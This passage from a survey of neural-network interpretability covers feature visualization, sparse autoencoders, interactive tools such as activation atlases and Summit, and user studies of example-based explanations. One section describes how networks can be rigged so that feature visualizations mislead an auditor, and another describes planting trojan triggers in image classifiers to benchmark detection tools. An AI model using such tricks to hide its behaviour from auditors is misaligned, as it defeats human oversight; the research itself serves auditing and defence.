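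To check whether a unit detects one thing at the very top of its range and something else below, the researchers looked at the distribution of its activations. They found a single smooth hump with no separate peak at the high end, but two causes with overlapping ranges of activation could also produce that shape. In either case, a person who has seen a unit's nine top images knows little about the next ten thousand.

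### Manipulated and misleading visualizations

The experiments on people leave open whether a feature visualization can be plainly wrong. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which it is. They started with a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts, and added a small classifier E that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. This classifier has an easy job, because gradient ascent begins with noise and its images never come to resemble photographs. Three more units combine these signals. With k as a large constant, one way to write them is

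B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

With k = 100 and some invented activations, the circuit works as follows.

| Input | F (feathers) | D (doughnuts) | E | B | C | A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photograph of feathers | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a doughnut | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise during gradient ascent | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

On photographs, A behaves exactly like the feather unit. During gradient ascent only D affects A, so the image gradually turns into a picture of a doughnut. By replacing D with a filter that encodes a fixed picture, the researchers made gradient ascent on units produce the Mona Lisa. When they manipulated the whole last layer of GoogLeNet, its accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

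A second trick, which needs no classifier, relies on the fact that synthetic images activate units far more strongly than photographs do. It adds a filter that stays at zero until the activation exceeds anything a photograph produces. Adding such filters to another network gave all 512 units in one layer nearly identical feature visualizations without changing the network's accuracy.

Few people would have a reason to do this, although Geirhos and colleagues imagine a company that wants to hide part of its model's behaviour from an auditor. They intended the circuit mainly as a proof of concept, and then looked for a similar separation in an ordinary network, GoogLeNet. In each layer, they compared the activations produced by photographs of a class with those produced by the class's feature visualization. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of cats, and 0 means no more similar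 than a photograph of a cat and one of an aeroplane. The feature visualizations scored close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network, and the similarity rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. This is convincing as a claim about how a network computes a prediction from pixels. It is too strong if it means that the visualizations give no information about natural images, since people who saw them in the 2020 experiment predicted the activations for photographs well above chance. An image can exaggerate the feature a unit responds to, and so activate the unit through an unusual computation, yet still show the right feature.

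The team also proved that better optimization cannot make the method reliable for networks in general. A perfect feature visualization gives the inputs with the highest and lowest activation, and many different functions share these. For example, suppose a unit has one input between 0 and 1, and its activation is 0 at 0 and 1 at 1. The activation might stay near 0 until the input reaches 0.99, or jump almost to 1 once the input passes 0.01. Both versions have the same extremes, but at an input of 0.5 the first is near 0 and the second is near 1. Researchers can rule this out only if they already know a great deal about the unit, for instance that its activation is a straight line in a single input.

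The proof concerns the worst case, and real units may behave more predictably. But the drop in accuracy at the 99th percentile is the kind of failure the proof would lead us to expect. The reasoning also seems to apply to top-activating photographs, which are extremes too, and Geirhos and colleagues cite later work that manipulated those as well. They recommend using feature visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and always alongside other methods. Tukey set a similar limit on exploratory plots.

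Photographs from a dataset cannot show what causes a network's behaviour if the cause is missing from the dataset. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Stephen Casper and colleagues studied this problem by planting trojans, which are hidden faults that make a network give a chosen wrong answer when a certain trigger appears in an image. For instance, if a network labels every picture with a small green star "cat", a dataset without green stars will never reveal the fault. Gradient ascent on the network's "cat" output might reveal it, because it can produce an image of a star even if no photograph in the dataset contains one.

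The benchmark has 12 trojans of three types and rates tools by how well they help people rediscover the triggers. The researchers planted the trojans themselves, so they know the right answers, as in the experiment on data scientists with planted data faults. They tested seven existing methods for synthesizing images and added two of their own. Synthesis did better than feature attribution and needed less information, since attribution can highlight a trigger only in an image that already contains it, but Casper's team still saw much room for improvement. The benchmark thus shows a use for synthetic images that top-activating photographs can't serve, though a tool that misses many planted trojans gives little assurance that a network has none.

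### Sparse autoencoders for vision

Most of the experiments so far explained single units, which may be the wrong things to explain. A sparse autoencoder looks for better directions. Many recent vision networks cut an image into small square patches and represent each patch by a long list of activations, h. The sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite that list as

h ≈ b + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …

where b is a constant, each w is a direction that stands for one feature, and each z is that feature's activation. Training rewards an accurate rewriting in which only a few of the z's are above zero. In a typical case from 2026, a list of 1,024 numbers becomes a sum of about 32 features out of 16,384.

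This partly answers the objection from 2013, since training selects directions for how compactly they describe the activations rather than for how coherent their top images look. But a compact description need not make sense to people. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained 27 combinations of sparse autoencoder, vision network and dataset. All of them captured 89% to 99% of the variation in the original activations, but several measures that others had proposed as signs of interpretability mostly did not agree with one another when applied to the features.

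One of the measures, which the researchers adapted from work on language models, resembles forward simulation. A language model reads short captions of the patches in five top-activating images, along with the feature's activation in each patch, and describes what the feature seems to represent. It then uses that description to predict the activations in ten other images, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the true values. The average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across the 27 combinations. A low score doesn't necessarily mean a feature is hard to understand, because the captions leave out much of what is in the images.

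Researchers still tend to interpret these features by their top-activating images, so the problem of dogs' eyes and faces comes back. It is worst in specialized datasets. If the top images for a feature all show birds with pale tails, the feature might represent the colour of the tail, its pose or the fact that the bird is flying. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, address this by changing the feature and drawing the result. For a feature with activation z and direction w, they replace the patch's list of activations with

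h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw

Setting γ to 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves the patch unchanged, and 2 doubles the feature's contribution. Suppose h = (4, 6), z = 5 and w = (0.6, 0.8), so the feature contributes (3, 4). Removing it gives (1, 2) and doubling it gives (7, 10). The program edits only the patches where the feature is most active, and a separate network turns the edited activations into a picture. In the bird example, amplifying the feature made the tail whiter without changing the pose. The method works much like the loan applicant's slider, but it changes a property inside the network instead of a value on a form.

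To test whether these reconstructions help, Gu and colleagues built a benchmark from pairs of photographs that the network represents similarly overall, but in which one feature is much more active in one photograph than in the other. A judge sees an explanation of the feature and picks the photograph in which it is more active. Because the network represents the two photographs similarly, the judge cannot succeed by relying on overall resemblance, as people could in the 2020 experiment. The benchmark has 1,000 features, with five pairs each, for each combination of dataset and vision network. The results below are for one of the two vision networks, on bird photographs and on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs.

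| Explanation | Birds (% correct) | ImageNet (% correct) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written description | 62.8 | 74.1 |
| Top-activating images | 66.3 | 74.7 |
| Top-activating images and reconstructions | 68.2 | 71.4 |
| Top- and low-activating images | 73.0 | 76.9 |
| Top- and low-activating images and reconstructions | 74.8 | 76.2 |

Adding reconstructions to the top- and low-activating images raised accuracy in seven of eight settings, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. Each figure has a sampling error of at least 0.6 points, so no single gain is strong evidence, but the gains are fairly consistent across settings. Adding ordinary photographs with low activations to the top-activating images helped more, raising accuracy by 1.7 to 6.9 points. This matches what Borowski and colleagues had found with people.

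The reconstructions also don't always show the intended change. When Gu and colleagues fed the edited pictures back into the network, the feature's activation had moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases. They had more success with features that describe the whole image, which they changed indirectly through many patch features at once. For these, the direction was right in 87% of cases. The network that draws the pictures may also fill in whatever usually accompanies a white tail, which would introduce an assumption about what looks natural, much as a regularizer does in feature visualization.

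The judge in this benchmark was GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that accepts images. The accuracies therefore show that such a model can use information in the reconstructions, not that people would understand the features any better. A model can compare twenty pictures without getting tired, whereas some participants in the 2020 experiment found synthetic images exhausting. It might also match textures that a person wouldn't notice. But a person might see at once that a tail has turned white when the model misses it.

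Another result suggests that reconstructions helped the judge match images more than they helped it understand the feature. In a smaller test on bird photographs, the judge first described the feature in one sentence, then chose between the photographs using only that sentence. It was right 67.3% of the time when it based the description on top- and low-activating images, and 67.1% when it also had reconstructions. When it could consult the images directly while choosing, reconstructions raised its accuracy from 69.4% to 72.9%. The test had only 1,000 pairs, so small differences are unreliable, but the benefit of the reconstructions did not carry over to the judge's descriptions. A person who wants to know what a feature represents needs to be able to describe it, or at least recognize it in a new case.

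There is a little evidence on how language models compare with people at such tasks. Chiaburu and colleagues asked 16 people to describe two features and predict their activations, as their language model had done. On the 14 images they could compare, the model's scores correlated with people's scores at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), so the model and the participants seem to have found some of the same images difficult. But the model did better than the average participant on both features, scoring 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water. A language model used as a judge may therefore overstate how much people learn from explanations, even if it ranks the explanations roughly as people do.

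Two features are too few to settle this, and the survey used a different language model, which worked from captions. Gu and colleagues' pairs would work just as well with human participants. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel put the cost of testing every unit in GoogLeNet at about $25,000 for 200,000 answers, or roughly 12 cents each. At that rate, showing people 5,000 pairs, once with reconstructions and once without, would cost about $1,250.

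## Interactive views of whole neural networks, 2015 to 2021

Testing units one at a time is slow, and it doesn't show how they work together. From 2015, researchers built interfaces that showed many units at once. An early one was the Deep Visualization Toolbox, which Jason Yosinski and colleagues released that year. It runs an image classifier on live webcam video and displays a layer's activations as a grid of small pictures, one for each unit. If the user selects a unit, its feature visualizations and the photographs that activate it most appear beside the live view. One unit responded to faces, and the bright spot in its picture moved as a person's face moved.

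The webcam also lets the user change the input. If she suspects that the unit detects only eyes, she can cover hers and see whether the spot fades, which she couldn't do with a fixed page of photographs. But she still has to pick one unit out of hundreds, and she learns only about that unit.

TensorFlow Playground, a web page for students, avoids the problem by using a tiny network. *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (2017) explains that people usually learn to choose the number of layers or units by programming and training many systems, which is slow. In the Playground, students change these settings with a click and watch the network learn to separate dots of two colours. The network's basic input variables are a dot's two coordinates, so a small coloured square can show a unit's activation for every possible input. GoogLeNet receives about 150,000 numbers, too many for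 any picture to show all of a unit's behaviour.

Two other tools dealt with larger networks. The Embedding Projector, from the same group at Google, draws the lists of numbers that a network has learned for words or other items as a cloud of points that the user can rotate. Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) describe ActiVis in *Summit* as a table with a column for each unit and a row for each instance or group of instances. A developer can use it to compare the activations for two classes, or for one image and its whole class.

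### Selecting a phrase to find others like it

A recurrent neural network reads text one word at a time and updates a list of activations, its hidden state, after each word. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, present a tool for finding out what the hidden state represents. It draws each unit as a line that rises and falls along the sentence. With hundreds of units the lines form a tangle, so the user starts from the text:

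1. She selects a phrase, such as "a little prince", and sets a threshold, say 0.3.
2. The program finds the units whose activations stay at or above the threshold for the whole phrase. She can also require them to be below it just before or after.
3. The program searches the dataset for other passages in which the same units stay on, and displays the best 50.

Suppose units 1, 2 and 4 stay on during her phrase. A passage ranks first if exactly those units are on, second if unit 5 is also on, and third if only units 1 and 2 are on.

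The interaction therefore returns examples. Caruana and colleagues similarly retrieved the training cases closest according to the trained model in 1999. Here the user can start with a phrase that interests her and the program finds the units, whereas top-activating examples require her to choose a unit first.

Strobelt and colleagues tried this on a network with 650 hidden states per layer, trained to predict the next word in *Wall Street Journal* text. When they selected the noun phrase "a very marked improvement", all the matches were noun phrases, although they started with different words. Selecting the beginning of a verb phrase returned mostly verb phrases. To check this tentative finding outside the tool, they computed the pattern of active units for every multi-word phrase in an annotated collection. The noun and verb phrases formed largely separate clusters.

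This check rules out the possibility that they happened to select unusual phrases. It doesn't show that the network uses the distinction to predict the next word. Noun and verb phrases also contain different words, which might separate the clusters even if the network represented nothing about grammar.

The team had first tried Shneiderman's order, overview before filtering, but found that overviews of the hidden states revealed few interpretable patterns in large datasets. They put LSTMVis online in June 2016 and recorded how people used it. Only about 10% of users tried the demonstration, and most of those stayed with the datasets from the explanatory video. A genomics researcher who approached the team used the tool on his own network and noticed that one layer used very few of its units. This is one of the few cases from this period in which someone other than a tool's creators reported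 finding something with it.

### Combining methods in one interface

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) argue in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* that machine learning researchers had developed powerful interpretability methods but displayed the results in simple heatmaps. Researchers in human-computer interaction, they write, had built rich interfaces, such as LSTMVis and ActiVis, but made little use of those methods. The article combines three methods in interfaces to GoogLeNet.

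Feature visualization represents every unit with an image. For a photograph of a Labrador, the user sees images of floppy ears and dog snouts instead of a list of numbered units.

The second is attribution, which estimates how much each unit contributed to a class's score. It multiplies the unit's activation by the rate at which the score rises as the activation increases. If a floppy-ear unit has an activation of 5, and a small increase in that activation raises the "Labrador retriever" score by 0.4 times as much, the unit's estimated contribution is 5 × 0.4 = 2. The estimate assumes the rate would stay the same if the activation fell to zero. Users can also click on a unit to see which units in earlier layers contributed to it.

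The third is matrix factorization, which reduces hundreds of units to a few groups. Suppose three units have activations of (4, 2, 0) at one position in the photograph, (2, 1, 0) at another and (0, 0, 3) at a third. Two groups, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3), are enough to describe all three positions, because the first position is twice the first group, the second equals the first group, and the third equals the second group. The program computes new groups for each photograph, so what a user learns about a group in one photograph doesn't carry over to another.

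Olah and colleagues call their interfaces speculative. The interfaces can be trusted only if each unit has a fairly consistent meaning, the feature visualization shows that meaning, and the attributions are sound. They consider attribution reliable between neighbouring layers, because the relationship there is almost linear, but are less sure of it between layers further apart. There is reason to doubt the feature visualizations, because in the later experiments photographs explained units better than synthetic images did.

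### Interfaces as a source of new concepts

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also argues that pictures can convey concepts that people have no words for. For example, GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear units that seem to respond to slightly different ear lengths, degrees of droop and surroundings. Labelling them all "floppy ear" would hide these differences.

In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, Carter and Nielsen (2017) make a broader version of this argument. People often treat a computer as a machine that answers questions, but its interface can also give them new representations to think with, as the inventors of maps and algebra did. For example, someone who uses Photoshop for long enough starts to plan in terms of layers and clone stamps.

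Their main example is a font tool built on a network that turns 40 numbers into an image of a letter. The tool makes a control for boldness by averaging the numbers for some bold fonts and subtracting the average for some ordinary ones. If each font had two numbers instead of 40, averages of (3, 5) and (1, 4) would give a "bolding" direction of (2, 1). Adding half of it to a font at (0, 2) would give (1, 2.5), a somewhat bolder font. Users can define their own controls by choosing examples, such as fonts with and without serifs.

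When the tool makes a capital A bolder, it thickens the lines but keeps the enclosed space at the top open, as in professional designs. A user might learn this principle by playing with the control, but she could also learn something false. Carter and Nielsen mention a "smile" direction that also made faces look more feminine, because more of the women than the men in the training data were smiling.

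They admit that it's hard to judge whether an interface helps people think in new ways, and propose waiting to see whether creators widely adopt such tools. Interpretability allows a quicker test. If an interface has given someone a useful concept of how a network works, she should be able to use that concept to make a surprising and correct prediction about the network.

### A map of a network's activations

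Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, provide such a test. An activation atlas is a map of what one layer of a network represents across a large dataset. The program makes it in four steps:

1. It runs a million photographs through GoogLeNet. For each photograph, it picks one position at random and records the activations of all the layer's units there, which might be a list of 512 numbers.
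2. It places each list as a point on a flat map, using an algorithm that tries to keep similar lists close together. The usual choice is UMAP.
3. It lays a grid over the map and averages the lists in each cell.
4. For each average, it synthesizes an image that produces similar activations.

It also labels each cell with the class that the activations support most, using the same kind of attribution as *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*.

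In a middle layer, the map runs from animal heads on one side through fur, legs and bare ground to beaches and water. This overview is easier to interpret than the ones the LSTMVis team had abandoned, probably because each cell contains a picture instead of dots. The user can also fade out everything that doesn't support a chosen class. For "fireboat", the remaining areas show windows, cranes and water, and the windows support "streetcar" even more strongly.

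Averaging can mislead the viewer. If a cell contains the lists (6, 0) and (0, 6), the average is (3, 3), and the synthesized image may show a blend that the network never produced for any photograph. Smaller cells reduce this risk but produce more pictures to look at.

The distances on the map are also unreliable. In 512 dimensions, 513 points can all be equally far apart, but on a flat page only three can, so any flat map must distort some distances. The axes have no fixed meaning either. A position on a PRIM-9 screen was a known weighted sum of the original variables, but UMAP moves points until their neighbourhoods roughly match those in the original data. Carter and colleagues warn that different settings can produce different maps. They also trace paths across the atlas, for example from one piece of fruit to many, but say they don't know what such a path corresponds to in the original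 activations. In *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues (2022) cite earlier research that found gaps between what users of such projections need and what the methods offer. They conclude that these limits reduce how much people can trust the resulting scatterplots.

### Editing photographs with the help of the map

To compare two similar classes, Carter and colleagues drew a different map, whose horizontal axis shows how much more an activation supports one class than the other. The projection determines only the vertical position. They looked for unexpected pictures near the edges and then pasted matching objects into photographs.

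| Photograph | Added object | Intended prediction | What the map had shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snorkel | A round, shiny metal object | Scuba diver | Activations that support "scuba diver" also support "steam locomotive" |
| Grey whale | A baseball | Great white shark | Activations that support "great white shark" also support "baseball" |
| Frying pan | Noodles | Wok | Noodles support "wok" more, but only slightly |

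A small baseball changed the prediction from "grey whale" to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". The team thinks the network detects a ball's red stitching the same way it detects a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. The noodles had less effect on the original prediction, as expected from their position near the middle of the map.

The team then tested ten such objects, each on 1,000 photographs of the relevant class. The prediction changed to the intended class in about two in five photographs, or half with the most effective size and corner. They also tried patches of random noise to check that the objects weren't just covering up evidence for the original class.

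The successful edits are good evidence that the map's creators learned true and surprising things about the network from it. Few people would think of adding a baseball to a photograph of a whale. The atlas therefore helps with a weakness of sliders, whose users rarely try the change that would prove them wrong. However, the edits came from an axis with a clear meaning, so they don't show that distances in the full atlas are reliable.

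The results are weaker evidence for the claim about new concepts. Carter and colleagues did learn something general, that one detector can serve for two things that merely look alike. But a plain list of the classes that each activation supports might have led them to the baseball without any synthetic images. Finding out whether the images helped would require giving some people the map and others the list, then counting each group's successful edits. The team tested only one network, and they say that not every comparison between classes reveals an effective object. They also acknowledge that a program that searched systematically could probably find more effective patches.

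### Summit and the connections between units

An atlas shows which activations occur but not how one layer produces the next. Carter and colleagues list this among its limits, and add that there is no way to match up the maps of two layers. Hohman, who had also led the work on Gamut, designed Summit with his colleagues to show the connections. For each class, it produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the important units and their influence on one another:

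1. For every photograph of the class, Summit finds each unit's highest activation anywhere in the image. In each layer, it records the strongest units that together make up at most 3% of the total. If the activations sum to 1,000 and the highest are 12, 10, 7 and 6, it records the first three, which sum to 29.
2. It counts how many photographs each unit was recorded for.
3. For each unit, it calculates how much every unit in the previous layer contributed at the strongest position, and records the top five. It counts these connections across photographs too.
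4. It runs a version of PageRank, the algorithm that Google first used to rank web pages, on the resulting network of units. A unit scores highly if it was often recorded itself and has strong connections to other high-scoring units.
5. It keeps the highest-scoring units in each layer and draws them as feature visualizations, with lines for the connections.

Summit uses all 1.2 million training photographs, whereas the atlas takes a random sample of activations. In Summit's graph for the tench, a yellow-brown fish, Hohman and colleagues found a unit that seemed to detect hands holding a fish, with connections from units for people, scales and fish. They conclude that the prediction depends on this unit. This is plausible because anglers often pose with their catch, so a network might well learn to use the hands.

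But the graph shows only that the unit is strongly active for these photographs and which units feed it. A unit that responded strongly to nearly every photograph would also have a high count, even if it did not help distinguish tench from other fish. One could test the conclusion by covering the hands and checking whether the prediction changes, much as Carter and colleagues tested theirs by adding a baseball.

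The main evidence for Summit, the atlas and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* is the discoveries their creators made with them. Like Prospector's case study, this evidence doesn't show how well the tools would work for other people. In these cases, the creators also know the network unusually well and choose which findings to publish.

### Links between visualization and interpretability research

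The people who built these tools came from both fields. Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas were established visualization researchers before they worked on TensorFlow Playground and the Embedding Projector at Google. They also co-authored TCAV, a 2017 interpretability method, with Been Kim, who had developed the Bayesian Case Model.

TCAV tests whether a concept the user chooses, such as stripes, matters to a network's predictions. The user supplies photographs of stripes and some random photographs. The program finds the direction in a layer's activations that best separates the two sets, then checks whether a small step in that direction would raise the score for "zebra". If it would for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the result is 0.8. TCAV only resembles the font tool, in that both turn a person's examples into a direction inside a network. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* cites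 TCAV as similar work from the same period and acknowledges feedback from Wattenberg and Jeff Heer, another visualization researcher. MIT's visualization group lists the article among its publications.

Many of these projects appeared in *Distill*, an online journal founded in March 2017 whose articles could contain interactive diagrams. Wikipedia's *Distill (journal)* lists Shan Carter, Chris Olah and Arvind Satyanarayan as its editors-in-chief, and all three co-wrote *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Justin Gilmer, a co-author of TCAV, stepped in as acting editor for that article. The community was so small that reviewers without ties to the authors were hard to find, and in Distill (2018) the editors described conflicts of interest as a challenge. Visualization researchers also published in the journal. Hohman's 2020 *Distill* article on interactive articles is a chapter of his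 thesis, which also has chapters on Gamut and Summit.

On 2 July 2021, Distill (2021) announced a hiatus of a year, possibly longer. Its volunteer editors were burnt out, having often spent 50 hours or more improving a single early article. They also no longer believed that interactive articles needed a journal. They had hoped that formal publication would earn these articles academic credit, but concluded that the main obstacle to producing them was the effort and the rare combination of scientific and design skills required. They encouraged authors to publish articles themselves or submit them to VISxAI, a visualization workshop.

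Olah, Carter and Ludwig Schubert, who had all worked on the atlas, also co-wrote *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a research programme called Circuits. *Zoom In* still focused on GoogLeNet and used feature visualizations to label units, but it looked for understandable algorithms in the weights that connect units rather than mapping activations. For example, one unit that detects cars receives positive weights from a window detector in the upper part of its view and from a wheel detector in the lower part. The atlas could show windows, wheels and cars, but not this arrangement. Summit had drawn connections between units a year earlier, but it reduced each connection to a single strength, so it would not show that the windows belong above the wheels.

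## Experiments on example-based explanations, 2019 to 2026

Most people who deal with a machine learning model see only its predictions, sometimes with a few examples to explain them. Since 2019, researchers have run controlled experiments on how such examples affect people. The results conflict, partly because participants were given different tasks. In some studies they rated their own understanding, in others they predicted the model's output, and in others they decided whether to accept it.

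### Opinions of a drawing recognizer

The largest of these studies took place on QuickDraw, a website where people draw an assigned object and a neural network classifies the drawing. In *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019) showed 1,150 users examples from the network's training data. Normative examples were other people's drawings of the assigned object. Comparative examples were drawings of other objects that resembled the user's drawing. If the network didn't recognize a user's crab, the normative examples might be typical crabs and the comparative examples similar-looking spiders.

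When the network failed to recognize a drawing, people who saw normative examples felt they understood the system better and thought it more capable. Comparative examples did not always improve people's opinions of the system, possibly because they sometimes exposed the network's limits and surprised people.

Both outcomes are ratings, and a higher rating isn't obviously better here. The network had just failed, so a user who came away more impressed may have been misled. A user who learns that the network confuses her drawing of a crab with a spider has learned about a real weakness, and could reasonably think less of the network. Finding out which examples taught people more would require asking them to predict which drawings the network would get wrong next.

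### Predicting the model's output

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal asked people to predict models' outputs. They collected 2,166 answers from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One kind of model judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. Half of the models' predictions in the test were wrong, so participants could not succeed by working out the true answer.

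In the forward simulation test, participants studied 16 cases with the model's predictions and predicted its output for up to 32 new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and predicted the output for the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, participants saw a case, the model's prediction for it and an altered version of the case. They predicted the model's output for the altered version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

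The example-based explanation came from a network that gives each input the class of its closest prototype. Some participants saw the prototype, a score, and up to six words or variables that contributed most to the match. Other participants saw a list of weights (LIME), a rule (Anchor), a step-by-step path to a counterfactual, or a combination. The table shows how much participants' accuracy changed, in percentage points.

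| Explanation | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Rule | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Path to a counterfactual | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Combination | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the 9.5-point gain is statistically significant, and its margin of error is almost as large as the gain. If no explanation had any effect, ten independent comparisons would still produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time. Accuracy in the counterfactual test also rose with every explanation, by 6 points on average. Participants answered the same questions twice, and no group did so without explanations, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Prototypes did about 4 points better than the average of the other four explanations, which is a fairer estimate of their advantage. That advantage may not be due to the prototypes alone,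 since participants also saw which words mattered.

Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people see them next to the input in question. In the forward test, participants had to remember what they had learned from 16 cases, which some said was hard. In the counterfactual test, they could compare the prototype with the input directly. In one example, a reviewer disliked a film but found it funny in places, and the model had classified the review as positive. The prototype was a review that described another film as "perfectly acceptable" though not great. The altered review was still a complaint followed by a "but", so participants could guess that the prediction would stay the same.

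A Dutch experiment also found no clear improvement in predicting new outputs. In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) invented a system that advises people with diabetes to take more or less insulin than usual. The 45 participants did not have diabetes but imagined that they did. A third saw only the advice, a third also saw a rule, and a third also saw two past situations, one from each side of the system's decision boundary. For a day at 8 degrees, the examples might be a day at 7 degrees, when the same low dose was right, and a day at 31 degrees, when a normal dose was right.

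After 18 practice situations, participants predicted the advice in 30 new ones and named the factor that decided it. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved their predictions. Rules helped people name the deciding factor, but examples did no better than no explanation. This is understandable, because the two days in the example show only that the advice changes somewhere between 8 and 31 degrees. Participants may have needed many more pairs to find where it changes. The task was also rather easy, since people without explanations named the right factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

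### Deciding whether the model is right

In practice, people usually want to know whether to accept an output, and they may pay little attention to its explanation. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether experiments in which people predict a model's output show how people will behave when they make their own decisions. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either four photographs of meals it classed as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognized.

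In the first experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time with either explanation, and 62% said they would prefer the AI that showed photographs. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. They were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendations, and 74% with both recommendations and explanations.

The two explanations led to similar accuracy when the AI was right. When it was wrong, people who saw photographs answered correctly 63% of the time, compared with 48% for people who saw ingredients. But 63% of participants preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and 65% trusted it more. Someone who had run only the first experiment would have wrongly concluded that, in the real task, the explanations would work equally well and people would like the photographs better. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments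 and got the same main results.

The researchers suspect that checking a list of ingredients takes more thought, so people who could skip it accepted the recommendation. The mistakes may also have been easier to see in photographs. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce and showed four plates of fries. But they designed these explanations by hand, and a real model could make a mistake and still retrieve photographs that look right.

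Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people whether a real image classifier had labelled photographs correctly. The photographs were either everyday images from ImageNet or dogs from 120 breeds. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the photograph's three nearest neighbours, which are the training images of the predicted class closest to it in the network's last convolutional layer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

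| Shown with the label and confidence | Everyday photographs | Dogs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing more | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Heatmap made without the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Nearest neighbours helped most with everyday photographs, but made people significantly worse at judging dogs. When Nguyen and colleagues recalculated the results for unmanipulated photographs in their natural proportions, the result for dogs reversed. People with nearest neighbours were right 82.9% of the time, compared with about 76% for people without them and 81.1% for a simple rule that accepts any label with at least 50% confidence.

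The likely reason is that the classifier was wrong about two thirds of the photographs in the original test, because the researchers had included many of its mistakes and many images altered to fool it. Suppose examples only make people accept more labels, so that they accept 90% of correct labels instead of 80%, and 50% of wrong labels instead of 40%. Whether this helps depends on how often the classifier is right.

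| Share of labels that are correct | Accuracy without examples | Accuracy with examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One third | 67% | 63% |
| Four fifths | 76% | 82% |

People behave the same way in both rows, and they are no better at telling right labels from wrong ones. These invented figures are close to the real results for dogs. The study also found that people generally accepted more labels when they saw explanations, and that explanations tended to make them accept wrong labels for the altered photographs of dogs.

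This can't explain the results for everyday photographs, where two thirds of the labels were also wrong but accuracy rose. There, people who saw nearest neighbours were better at rejecting wrong labels. For example, when the classifier called a bee-eater a lorikeet, three pictures of lorikeets showed a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked. With dogs, the neighbours often belonged to a breed that looked almost the same as the right one. A person who can't tell a Gordon setter from a mountain dog will see three similar dogs and take them as confirmation of the label.

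The comparison may also understate how much examples help. Before each question, every participant saw a definition of the label and three random training images of that class. Participants who were given nothing more had therefore already seen examples, so the study measured the benefit of three further, better-chosen ones.

Eleven machine learning researchers took the same test with everyday photographs. The six who saw nearest neighbours were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the five who saw GradCAM heatmaps. This difference is not statistically significant at the usual threshold, even if all 330 answers are treated as independent, although Nguyen and colleagues describe the neighbours as significantly more useful to experts.

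Valerie Chen and colleagues (2023) compared examples with explanations that score the input variables, and asked participants to think aloud as they decided whether to rely on an AI. The scores increased overreliance, and people made better decisions with examples. Participants decided when to override the AI by using their own intuitions, for instance about the likely answer or about what is difficult for an AI. But thinking aloud can itself change how people use explanations. When Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people talk through the meal task, eight preferred the photographs. Participants in the prediction experiment had also preferred them, but people who made the same decisions silently had not.

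### Do people see the similarity that the model sees?

A viewer can follow the reasoning of a prototype network such as ProtoPNet only if the patches it matches also look similar to her. *HIVE* (Sunnie Kim, Nicole Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this with ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, a decision tree in which each step checks whether a certain prototype is present in the photograph. The whole project had 950 online participants, 50 for each combination of method and task.

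Participants rated how similar each prototype was to the matching part of a bird photograph. For ProtoTree, their ratings had almost no correlation with the model's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the correlations were −0.25 and −0.52 in two tasks, and neither was statistically significant. The reported p-values are consistent with a sample of only ten items. With so few items, the true correlation could be moderately positive even when the observed one is −0.25, so the mismatch between participants' ratings and the model's scores is better established for ProtoTree than for ProtoPNet.

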